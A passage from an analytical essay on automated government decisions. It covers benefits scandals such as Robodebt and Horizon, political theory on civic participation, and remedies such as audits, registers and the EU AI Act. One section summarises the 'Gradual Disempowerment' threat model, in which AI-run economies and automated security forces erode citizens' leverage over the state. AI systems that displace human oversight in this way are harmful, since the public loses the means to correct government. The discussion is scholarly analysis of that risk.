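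The claim fits the wider public a little better. Most people in Britain took no interest in Horizon until they saw the drama, four years after the High Court had ruled. But few had heard of Horizon before then, so its good record can't have reassured many of them. In Australia and the Netherlands, many voters wanted a tough line on benefit fraud. Dutch politicians had demanded one in 2013, after reports that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently. Voters who approve of strict enforcement may be paying close attention and still have no sympathy for the people it affects.

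Automation bias may explain why a helpline worker or an investigator believed what the computer showed. It doesn't explain why managers who had written warnings from their own lawyers took so long to act. The 2014 advice on averaging, the Dutch memo and Clarke's advice all reached the organisations years before they put things right. Money is a simpler explanation. MiDAS brought in revenue, Robodebt was supposed to save the budget a great deal, and subpostmasters covered shortfalls that the Post Office would otherwise have had to cover. All four errors favoured the organisation making them, as one would expect from the research on tolls and property taxes.

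Apparent reliability probably did the most harm by affecting how officials and courts treated complaints. When a system works for nearly everyone, a person who reports an error looks careless or dishonest, and the English legal presumption that computers work correctly turned that suspicion into a rule of evidence. Bawn's discussion of credible alarms suggests that a lone complainant with money at stake is easy to doubt, and the subpostmasters got further once 555 of them sued together.

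### The failures nobody finds

These cases can't settle the question, because we know about them only through people who complained. If a faulty program had made everyone complacent, there would have been no lawsuit or inquiry, and it wouldn't be on any list of scandals. The fact that victims complained in all the famous cases therefore doesn't show that victims of automated errors always complain.

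The harm in the famous cases was also hard to miss, because people got a bill, lost their wages or went to court. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh add Arkansas and Idaho, where disabled people's home care fell by 20 to 50 per cent after algorithms replaced nurses' assessments, until courts stepped in.

Errors that are harder to notice can last longer than any of the scandals. The UK's National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the government had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, with some mistakes going back to 1985. Most were women who hadn't received increases that depended on their husbands' records. They had little reason to suspect an error because the payments arrived regularly and looked normal. But officials made many of these mistakes while working by hand with old computer systems and complicated rules, so people can overlook a small, steady error whether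 or not software caused it.

Hidden failures are also hard to look for when agencies don't disclose their software. According to iTnews, Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they were automating them. A random check of old decisions at the other 19 would be better evidence about complacency than another inquiry into a scandal.

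| Case | How long it ran | Who objected early | What happened to complaints | What forced a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | Government lawyers, then recipients | Centrelink fixed single debts and kept averaging | A test case in the Federal Court |
| MiDAS | 2013 to 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | Many people learned of the accusation too late to appeal | Lawsuits |
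| Dutch childcare benefits | All-or-nothing rule until 2019, risk model 2013 to 2020 | Parents, then an in-house lawyer | Courts upheld the debts | The Ombudsman, two MPs and the press |
| Horizon | Prosecutions from 2000 to about 2014 | Subpostmasters | The Post Office blamed the person complaining | A group lawsuit, then an act of parliament |
| Aged-care tool | Since November 2025 | Older people, families and assessors | Reviewers changed some results, but assessors still can't | Nothing yet |

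## Whether citizens lose the habit and skill of self-government

People who worry about inattentive citizens usually assume that government will eventually make mistakes. An older argument is that people are worse off when they stop taking part in government, even if it never makes a mistake, because taking part develops abilities they would otherwise lose. If this is right, more reliable software won't solve the problem and could make it worse, since government failures are part of what draws people into politics.

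### The good despot

People in Victorian Britain liked to say that despotism would be the best form of government if only one could be sure of a good despot. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, published in 1861, grants for the sake of argument that such a ruler would pass good laws, appoint the best officials and tax people lightly and fairly. He then asks what would become of the people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

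1. Hardly anyone thinks seriously about public questions without expecting it to have some practical effect.
2. Under a despot it has no effect, however well he governs.
3. Nearly everyone therefore stops thinking about public questions, and stops caring about the country, because people don't care for a country they can do nothing for.
4. The most important part of good government is improving the people themselves.
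5. A government that does everything else well but leaves its people passive is therefore a bad one.

The first three steps are claims about how people behave, and the fourth is a judgement about what government is for. Someone who thinks government exists to provide services could accept the first three without being troubled. But Mill also argued that a good despot leaves people unable to resist a bad one. He thought the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

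This resembles the earlier invented example, in which citizens stopped checking reliable software and its error rate then rose. Those citizens could have started checking again once someone told them about the change. But if Mill is right, they might no longer have known how, or cared enough to try.

Mill thought a good despot was almost impossible because no one man would have time to follow every branch of government in every district. Software makes that objection weaker than it was in 1861. It is less clear that automating benefits decisions would erode citizens' habit and skill of self-government, as Mill feared a good despot would, because that depends on what counts as taking part in government.

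Mill's main examples in *Considerations on Representative Government* are jury service and parish offices. He thought these gave lower-middle-class Englishmen a much wider outlook than working at a desk or shop counter, because they had to weigh interests other than their own. A woman checking her housing benefit is looking after her own interests, and software that replaces the agency's clerks takes over officials' work rather than hers. By Mill's reasoning, automation would do more harm if it replaced juries, or the ordinary citizens who sit on some tribunals and local committees.

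Mill also accepted that a despot who allowed a free press and local self-government would avoid much of the harm, though he doubted that such an arrangement could last. A democracy with an automated tax office has both a free press and local self-government.

Mill's views on who was capable of self-government deserve suspicion. Later in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he argues that some peoples are not ready for representative government and that foreign rule can benefit them. He had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Claims that people lack political capacity can easily become excuses for denying them a say in government.

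### Guardians and stewards

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician and writer, worried more about routine administration. In *Democracy in America*, he feared that democratic nations would end up with guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined a power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" that met people's needs, managed their affairs and spared them the trouble of thinking. People would tolerate this power because they had elected it.

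Tocqueville argued that people in equal societies live apart from one another, absorbed in private comforts, while the state takes over more and more of their ordinary affairs. He thought that being overruled in small things every day wears down their will more than obeying on a few great occasions would, until they are no longer fit even to choose their rulers. He therefore considered it especially dangerous for people to lose their freedom in minor matters.

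Tocqueville gives a better reason than Mill to worry about automating routine decisions, but he was describing a state that constantly hinders people with small rules. A program that pays a pension without asking for a form saves the pensioner a chore and doesn't overrule her. A program is closer to what he feared if it sets how much help she gets at home and nobody who has met her can change the result.

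Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born French politician, asked much less of citizens. In *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a speech given in Paris, Constant (1819) argued that freedom for the ancient Greeks meant a share in power, whereas modern people mainly want to run their own lives. Representative government lets them do so, much as a rich man hires stewards to manage his land, though a sensible landowner still keeps an eye on his stewards. He warned that people busy with private pleasures may give up their political rights too easily, encouraged by rulers who offer to spare them every trouble "except those of obeying and paying".

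Constant's main reason for keeping those rights is that private happiness isn't safe without them. This assumes that rulers may misbehave, so it doesn't show that people lose anything when every decision is correct. Constant also says that people are meant for self-development as well as happiness, and that political liberty is the best means of self-development, which is close to Mill's view. But the landowner in Constant's analogy only has to supervise his steward. A few alert citizens and regular elections might therefore satisfy Constant, as they would satisfy Schudson, who describes a "monitorial citizen."

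### Decisions that nobody can follow

A modern version of the argument is about understanding. The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for government organised around algorithms, which shape the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in making them. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he worries about systems that people adopt because they work, not about computers seizing power.

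He models his argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund argues that citizens are entitled to reasons they can understand and accept, which experts may be unable to give. So even if political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, Estlund denies that putting those people in charge would make government more legitimate.

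Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely to meet that standard. His own argument is that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding. He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of government even if decisions improve.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, some of which store each item wherever there is room while an algorithm keeps track of it. The workers know why the system exists but can't find anything without it. He thinks citizens need to know more than why a system exists when government can force its decisions on them. If a woman knows only that a program picks out likely tax evaders, she can't dispute the factors that made it pick her.

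The second premise fits some kinds of software better than others. Danaher gives three reasons why algorithms are hard to inspect: companies and agencies keep them secret, programmers often can't explain what learned models produce, and each program depends on many others. Software that applies fixed rules avoids the second of these problems, though Australia's aged-care tool shows that an agency can leave even a rules-based system unexplained. Few citizens could follow tax law when clerks applied it, either, but they could ask an accountant. A realistic standard might therefore be whether an independent expert can follow the decision and explain it to the person affected.

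Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity isn't wrong in itself but makes government illegitimate when it leads officials to violate the public's rights or their own obligations, and that algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the same sense. This may be a good reply if an algorithm governs alone. It matters less for a benefits agency, which has obligations to claimants whatever software it buys.

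Danaher's argument, unlike Mill's, doesn't depend on people becoming less capable. Even a retired judge with every political skill could receive a refusal that nobody can explain. Danaher also thinks algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders and might, with careful design, be less biased than officials. He therefore doubts that blocking them would be right, and thinks government may have to give up some public understanding for better results.

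### When government needs people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of influence that citizens couldn't prevent by paying attention. They argue that governments listen to citizens partly because of elections, but also because the state needs them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the police. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they say this dependence helped push states to extend political rights. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to listen. Automated security forces would also be less likely than human ones to refuse an order.

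If a tenth of households refused to pay their taxes in protest, a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from households would lose 8 per cent of its income and probably have to negotiate. A government that gets only 10 per cent from households would lose 1 per cent and could wait. The protesters would have much less leverage in the second case, even if they were just as well informed and determined.

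The best real comparison is with states funded by oil, which Kulveit and colleagues say can become more independent of their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross has found that oil makes authoritarian governments more likely to survive, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil to cause authoritarianism. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

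Votes can also give people influence when the state doesn't need their labour, as research on policy feedback among American pensioners suggests. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while those in power have reasons to respect them. No country has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people, so nobody knows how well elections alone would protect them.

Automating benefits decisions wouldn't by itself cause this loss of leverage, because the government would still need taxpayers. But it would remove caseworkers who might have refused to carry out an unlawful policy. Citizens' inattention could also make the loss harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect an early stage with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, and people pleased with these improvements may not ask how much influence they still have.

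### People who would rather not take part

Many people don't want the activity that Mill thought was good for them. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse concluded in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), from focus groups and a 1998 national survey, that most Americans don't want to make political decisions, offer much advice to those who do, or know the details. These Americans want democracy to exist but, like a stealth bomber, to usually go unnoticed. But they strongly object to decision-makers who use their position to benefit themselves.

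Theiss-Morse (2002) reports in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* that 86 per cent of respondents thought elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action. Sixty per cent thought compromise was really just selling out. One woman in a focus group said she had gone to a city council meeting because a class required it, but now that she no longer had to go, she stayed at home, where it was warm and *Wheel of Fortune* was on.

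People like this might find software ideal because it has no career to advance and no friends to favour, but the organisation that runs it has interests, as the four scandals described earlier showed. Stealth democracy also depends on people being able to step in when they want to. Mill and Tocqueville would say that people lose this ability if they never use it. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse assume that it will be there when needed, and surveys of people's preferences can't show who is right.

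Americans may also be less averse to politics than this research suggests. In *Who Wants to Deliberate*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues asked people whether they would join a discussion of political issues, and also invited them to a real one with their member of Congress. Interest was more widespread than the researchers expected, and strongest among people less likely to take part in ordinary party politics. The team called it "deeply misleading" to picture Americans as willing to submit to rule by experts or the rich just to avoid politics, according to the University of Colorado (2011). But an invitation to talk with a member of Congress is rare and rather flattering, and people who accept one may still not want to check an agency's calculations.

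Defenders of epistocracy go further and argue that politics is often bad for people. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), argues that it tends to make people more partisan and hostile. Theiss-Morse cites an experiment that supports part of this. When students discussed race with others who shared their views, the unprejudiced became about half a point less prejudiced on a seven-point scale, while the prejudiced became about one and a half points more prejudiced. This is a reason to doubt that all participation is educational, but it doesn't show that experts would govern well, or that anyone could remove them if they governed badly.

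A milder defence of automation is that citizens who no longer have to correct routine errors can attend to larger questions, such as how generous benefits should be. Tocqueville would doubt that they could judge those questions well without practice on smaller ones. They may also spend the time on things other than politics. If they use it as Prior's television viewers used their extra channels, only those already keen on politics will give it more attention. Constant would not object to that as long as the rest still watched their stewards in government.

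### Does taking part teach anything?

In 2002, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse said they had searched for credible evidence that taking part in politics makes people more understanding of others or better at making decisions, but found none. They accepted that participation could do some good when people already appreciate how diverse a society is and how frustrating democracy can be. Later research has produced some evidence on both sides.

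Jury service is useful evidence here because it was one of Mill's own examples and courts choose jurors partly by chance. *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), by John Gastil and colleagues, matched court records with voting records for thousands of Americans. People who had seldom voted before became somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury, compared with similar people who had reported for service but never deliberated. The effect was small, and the study found no general effect for civil trials. Voting more often is a change of habit and doesn't necessarily mean that jurors became more skilled at self-government.

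Most other evidence compares people who choose to participate with people who don't, and the participants may have been more confident to begin with. Erik van Ingen and Tom van der Meer dealt with this by following the same Dutch people over several years. In *Schools or Pools of Democracy?* (2016), they found that members of associations were more politically engaged mainly because engaged people joined, and that joining did little to change their engagement.

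A randomised study in Sierra Leone also found that several years of practice at making decisions together did little to change how villages governed themselves. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel (2012) studied a project that gave money to 118 villages, chosen by lottery from 236, and required them to include women and young people in deciding how to spend it. The villages ended up with better public facilities, but women and young people had no more say in later village decisions than they did in the villages that weren't chosen. Customs that keep women out of decisions may be too strong for one project to change, even if the women learned something from it.

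Studies have found mixed results on whether paying people to vote leads them to learn about politics. Peter Loewen and colleagues (2008) found that paying young people in Quebec to vote did little to make them learn about politics. Victoria Shineman (2018) found that people in San Francisco became better informed when she paid them to vote.

What people learn may depend on whether anyone listens to them. Theiss-Morse describes an experiment in which a decision-maker chose selfishly. Participants who could first tell the decision-maker what they wanted ended up more upset than those who could not. She also draws on Jane Mansbridge's study of New England town meetings, in which a farmer admitted that he felt inferior to the better speakers. He estimated that forty per cent of the people on his road stayed away from the meetings, many for the same reason.

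These results fit Mill's argument better than they first appear to. Mill starts from the claim that people make an effort only if they expect it to have some effect, which implies that a powerless farmer won't learn much from a meeting. By the same reasoning, a claimant who appeals to an agency that never reverses a decision is probably learning to give up. If automation spares her that experience, she loses very little political education. She would lose more if she had been able to get a faulty rule changed.

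AI might also help some people who now find it difficult to take part. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that includes a proposal to use AI to explain official language and help people turn their everyday experience into arguments for public debate. This could help someone like the farmer make his case, though it is worth testing whether he would become better at arguing or just more dependent on the program.

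All these studies measure whether people gain something by taking part, but the worry about automation is that they lose something by stopping. Evidence of such loss comes mainly from workplaces. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. The doctors also practised their skill constantly, while most citizens have never appealed against a decision and so have less skill to lose.

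Tocqueville's central claim, that people who stop managing small matters become worse at choosing their rulers, is untested for automated decisions. So is the assumption that checking one's own tax or benefits is practice for politics. The study suggested earlier, in which an agency automates half of its districts a year before the rest, could test both, but the gap would have to be much longer than a year because Mill and Tocqueville expected the changes they described to take a generation or more. Researchers could ask residents of both halves to find the mistake in a deliberately faulty decision letter, name the body that hears appeals and draft a complaint. Before the next election, they could also test how much residents knew about the parties' policies.

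## Ways to keep faults visible

A government can try to catch its software's mistakes by helping citizens notice them or by paying auditors to look for them. Most reforms so far have relied on citizens, giving them information in letters or on a public website. Field experiments give more support to paying auditors, although some faults are hard to find without help from the people they affect.

### Better letters

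The cheapest remedy is a decision letter that says software was involved, lists the facts behind the decision, gives reasons and explains how to appeal. It mainly helps people who stay quiet because they don't know about the software or how to challenge a decision, and does less for people who have given up.

The list of facts may matter more than the mention of software. People in the emissions experiment caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that required knowing the rules. A claimant who sees "wages in March: €1,240" can compare it with her payslip. If the letter also lists the allowances she didn't get and the reason for each, some of the harder errors become easy to spot. For example, she can notice that an allowance was refused because her son was wrongly recorded as not disabled, even if she doesn't know the rules on disability allowances.

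The wording of official letters can change what people do. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) worked with the American tax authority to write to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit after an earlier notice. A second letter prompted some of them to claim, and using simpler wording or clearly stating how much money was at stake each led more people to claim. But those letters offered money to people the agency had already judged to be probably eligible. No published trial seems to have tested whether telling people about the software behind a decision makes them more likely to find errors or appeal.

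For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks asked members of the British public how public bodies should explain their algorithms. Participants wanted information that was easy to understand and that different groups could find, including people without an internet connection. This supports sending paper letters, which reach people who would never look for a website.

### Publishing error rates

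In the earlier invented example, citizens still believed the software got 2 per cent of decisions wrong after the rate had risen to 10 per cent. An agency could correct this belief by checking a random sample of decisions every year and publishing the result.

A single average can mislead the people most at risk, though. Suppose the software makes 20,000 errors in a million decisions, and 6,000 of them affect 30,000 seasonal workers. The published error rate is 2 per cent, but the rate is 20 per cent for seasonal workers and about 1.4 per cent for everyone else. With the costs assumed earlier, a check is worth €100 to a seasonal worker and about €7 to anyone else. Since a check costs €30, only seasonal workers should make one. Publishing a rate for each group would let them see this, whereas they would wrongly conclude from the average that checking isn't worthwhile.

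Agencies can publish how often people win their appeals more easily than they can publish an error rate, and the figure helps people decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble. Publishing it doesn't necessarily improve decisions. The UK has published tribunal results for disability benefits for years, and claimants have continued to win a large share of hearings.

Publishing results can lead to improvements even if few citizens use them. Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared Wisconsin hospitals whose safety results appeared in a widely distributed report with others that received their results privately or not at all. The hospitals in the public report did more to improve. Patients hardly changed which hospital they used, so managers were probably trying to protect their reputations. The researchers had not chosen the publicly rated hospitals at random, but the result fits the earlier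 evidence from ratings of English councils.

### Test errors and cases decided twice

Laboratory studies of machine operators suggest that people stay more alert if they experience the machine's failures or occasionally do its job themselves. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience a decision aid's failures during training, and these participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not completely. In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues had participants in the flight simulator monitor the aircraft's systems by hand for ten minutes. They then caught more of the computer's failures.

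Airports already use planted errors. Screening software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, and the screener finds out afterwards whether she caught them. Airports do this because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An official who reviews software that is right 98 per cent of the time is in much the same position as the volunteers who rarely saw a target.

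No benefits or tax agency seems to have published a trial of either method on officials who check automated decisions. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, ran a similar test. It invented 12 people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names, online or by telephone. Eleven of the applications succeeded. The auditors were looking for wrongful payments, but they could also test for wrongful refusals by inventing people who qualify. Planting errors in real claimants' letters would be wrong, because claimants who missed them would lose money.

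Periodic manual handling could also serve as an audit. Suppose officials decide 10,000 of the million cases from scratch, without seeing the software's answers. If officials get 8 per cent wrong, the software gets 2 per cent wrong and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 970 cases. The software will be wrong in only about 180 of these, so the agency would need to review the disagreements carefully before blaming it. If the software's error rate drifts up to 10 per cent, disagreements will rise to about 1,640, and the agency would notice the increase before anyone had worked out who was right.

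Such an arrangement costs money and slows some decisions, but it would also maintain some officials' skills. Those skills matter if the agency ever has to switch the software off. Wuttke and colleagues call this problem dependency.

### Registers and armchair auditors

Registers are public lists of the algorithms a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in September 2020, with a handful of entries each. The following year, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised both registers as "ethics theater". They argued that the registers made municipal AI look ordinary and uncontroversial when similar systems had done serious harm in welfare.

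A register of automated tools can fill slowly, as the UK's did. The government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool and its effect on decisions, in November 2021. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, of which officials had added 53 in the previous 12 months. Voluntary publication had therefore produced about six records in the first two and a half years.

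Ministers made the standard compulsory for central government in 2024. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use it, said in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that teams that agree in a meeting won't necessarily file their records immediately. Her team had to draw up a plan to persuade them. The number of records reached 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and a later count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* was 136, from 73 public bodies.

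Nobody outside government can say what share of the tools the published records cover. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says the records that departments had published by December 2025 give "a full picture" of central government services. But they covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and the target left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many services. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*, a press release from a British digital rights group, puts the number of public contracts for AI at about 1,500. Many of those will have nothing to do with decisions about people, so the gap doesn't show how many records are missing, but it does suggest that the 136 records may cover only a small share of the tools.

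The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows agencies to withhold details to protect law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or to stop people "gaming" a process. These grounds are reasonable, but they apply most strongly to fraud-detection software bought from a private supplier, where some of the worst errors have occurred. An internal assessment of a British program that flags suspicious claims for benefit advances found that it disproportionately selected people of some ages and nationalities. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment in 2024 through a freedom of information request, which required knowing what to ask for.

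Published accounts of the register report how many records it holds but not how many people read them. The Government Digital Service lists a March 2026 evaluation of how far the records increase public understanding and trust, but does not give the results.

From 2010 the British government pressed English councils to publish every payment over £500, and ministers predicted that an army of "armchair auditors" would check the figures at home. Ben Worthy (2015) found that the data had brought some extra accountability but that, as Downs would have expected, the public had not used it widely. It mostly gave journalists, campaigners and political opponents occasional material, with unpredictable results.

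A register can still be useful with only a few users if they are the right ones. An advice charity that sees hundreds of refusals could use it to learn that one program produced them all. For that purpose, the register's completeness would matter more than its number of visitors.

### Helping villagers to watch their clinic

Citizens might monitor government more if somebody gave them information and helped them organise. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested this in 50 rural communities in Uganda. In half of them, chosen at random, local organisations told residents how their public health clinic was performing and held meetings where residents and staff agreed on improvements. A year later, residents were monitoring the clinics more and staff seemed to be working harder. Deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the other communities. The results, published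 in 2009, became a standard argument for community monitoring.

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tried to repeat the programme as closely as possible on a larger scale. Their main comparison covers 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Residents near the centres chosen for the programme received a report card comparing their centre with the district average. Community meetings drew about 100 people on average, and about 50 residents then met the staff to draw up a joint agreement. Organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

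After 20 months, the programme had not made citizens monitor their health centres more. The estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small increase. People used the centres no more than before, and child deaths did not fall overall. Patients did receive slightly better treatment and were slightly more satisfied. Raffler and colleagues think the programme influenced staff directly, perhaps because the report cards made them feel watched or showed them they were falling behind.

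The two trials could both be right. Health in Uganda had improved greatly in the ten years between them, which left less to gain. In the later trial, the programme did reduce mortality in the areas with the least development and the most child deaths. Similar projects elsewhere have had mixed results, and the researchers found the effects were broadly larger where health was worse at the start. But the later trial was much larger, so its finding on citizen monitoring deserves more weight.

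Faults in automated decisions seem harder for citizens to notice than faults in clinics. In the areas without the programme, 73.5 per cent of households thought the community would find out if a health worker didn't come to work. Villagers can see an empty clinic and talk about it. But when a computer program refuses several people the same allowance, they don't know one another and can't see what the others received. The slight improvement in treatment is more encouraging, because it suggests that showing staff their own results can help even if citizens do nothing.

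### Auditors compared with villagers

Benjamin Olken (2007) compared official audits with monitoring by citizens in one experiment covering more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials in some randomly chosen villages learned in advance that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. In other villages, Olken's team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms.

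Engineers estimated how much money had gone missing by digging samples out of the finished roads, working out what the materials and labour should have cost, and comparing this with what the village claimed to have spent. Missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points when an audit was certain. Inviting more citizens had little effect on average.

The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, but not from materials. A labourer knows if she hasn't been paid, and she gains by objecting. If a road has too little gravel, every villager loses a little, and few can tell. Benefits software could produce both kinds of fault, by stopping someone's payment or by paying everybody slightly too little.

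As a side effect, officials who expected an audit gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, presumably because this was harder for auditors to object to. A learned model's judgement of whether a family is at risk is also harder to audit than a road, because experts may disagree about the right answer. But the Brazilian audits described earlier also reduced corruption, so the evidence for official inspection comes from more than one country.

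### What random audits find and miss

Federal rules already require American states to draw random samples of unemployment benefit payments and refusals every week and reinvestigate them. Michigan was subject to these rules while its MiDAS system was making false accusations of fraud. The audits may not have stopped the accusations because the samples cover current decisions, and many of the accusations concerned benefits from years before. When an agency automates a new kind of decision, it has to add those decisions to the sample.

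Auditing a random sample of 5,000 from a million decisions would easily reveal the faulty child maintenance rule in the earlier example, since the sample would contain about 400 of the 80,000 errors. If re-examining a case costs €200, the audit costs €1 million, while the rise in the error rate cost citizens €80 million a year.

If a fault affects only 200 people, the sample would contain one of them on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it would contain none. Even if one turned up, the error would look like an isolated slip. But if one wronged person in twenty complains, the agency will receive about ten complaints about the same obscure rule, and it could spot the pattern by sorting complaints by rule. Fire alarms can therefore find small faults that patrols miss, as long as somebody reads the complaints together.

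### Ombudsmen, courts and panels

An ombudsman receives complaints from all over the country, so she is well placed to read them together. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Dutch National Ombudsman can start investigations on their own initiative, but the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman needs a complaint referred by an MP. Giving the UK ombudsman the same power would cost little, but it would not be enough, since Robodebt continued for more than two years after the Australian ombudsman first examined it.

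Courts can force a government to act, including through collective cases, but usually only after people have been harmed, as with Robodebt and Horizon. They can sometimes act earlier. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to find likely welfare fraud. Campaign groups and a trade union federation brought the case, and they didn't need to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The court held that SyRI intruded too far into private life, partly because outsiders couldn't verify how it worked. Groups can bring such cases only where the law lets them sue on the public's behalf and someone pays the lawyers.

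Citizens' panels try to find faults before an agency starts using software, which is when Green wants the public to have its say. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reconstructed a rare detailed example from Amsterdam. The city built a program called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and worked unusually hard to make it fair. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, objected to the whole idea. The city ran a pilot anyway, found that the program was still biased and no better than its caseworkers, and abandoned it.

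The council's objection didn't stop the pilot, so the test results probably had more influence than the panel. But the recipients asked whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all, a question the technical work had not addressed.

Governments can also easily hold a panel once and never repeat it. Of the 50 projects using AI in public participation in the OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, 32 were pilots or one-off efforts. Citizens simulated by AI can't report that their payments were wrong, but the OECD warns that governments may be tempted to consult them in place of real people.

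### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains several of these remedies on paper. It treats certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Public bodies must register their use of such a system in an EU database and assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must also tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

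Most of this does not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties, including the impact assessment and the duty to tell people, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates now depend on the system:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
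| New system that is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing, unchanged system for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters most for citizens because it covers software that agencies already have. If a supplier lawfully puts one copy of a program into service before the duties begin, later copies of the same design get the same extra time. A benefits agency could therefore install one of these copies in 2028 and have until August 2030 to comply.

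The right to an explanation and the duty to register are in parts of the Act that the postponement doesn't mention, and those parts have applied since August 2026. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027. Until a court rules on whether the right can be used before then, claimants can't be sure of getting an explanation under the Act.

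The 2026 regulation also reduced the information that suppliers must enter in the database. A supplier can argue that its system poses too little risk to count as high-risk, even though its use is on the list. It must still register the system, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or name the countries where it has sold the system. Those details would have helped an outsider to challenge the claim. Police and migration systems go into a part of the database that the public can't see.

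Enforcement is also uneven. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that, a year after the deadline, several member states had not appointed the authorities that will supervise these systems.

The Act may not cover some of the software that has done the most damage. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so an identical European scheme might fall outside the Act. The EU's older data protection law would still apply, because it covers fully automated decisions of any kind. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how such a decision used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

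The UK has moved in the other direction. It used to allow fully automated decisions with significant effects only if a law authorised them, a contract required them or the person had consented. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make such decisions if they tell people about them, let people comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits apply where they use sensitive data such as health records. These safeguards mostly take effect only after somebody objects. The change may affect benefits less than private companies' decisions, because a 1998 law already lets a computer decide benefit claims on behalf of the minister.

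The UK's transparency register is based on government policy, not an act of parliament. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on the issue, argues that the country has no effective and coherent mandatory rules to ensure that automated systems comply with human rights. This leaves out data protection and equality law, but it is fair to say that no single British law requires an agency to show that its software works before using it.

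Australia has promised a general law on automated government decisions. As well as explanations and reviews, the Robodebt Royal Commission wanted independent experts to be able to examine agencies' rules and algorithms. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but it is still a plan. A narrower duty began on 10 December 2026. Agencies and companies that use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects must now describe the kinds of decision in their privacy policies. Very few people read a privacy policy before claiming a pension, so the descriptions will mostly help journalists and lawyers.

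Australia's experience with softer rules is discouraging. Government policy requires agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. In February 2026, the news site Region (2026) reported research showing that many agencies were not doing this properly. It also reported that the government had scrapped a promised advisory body on AI.

### Leaving the work to citizens

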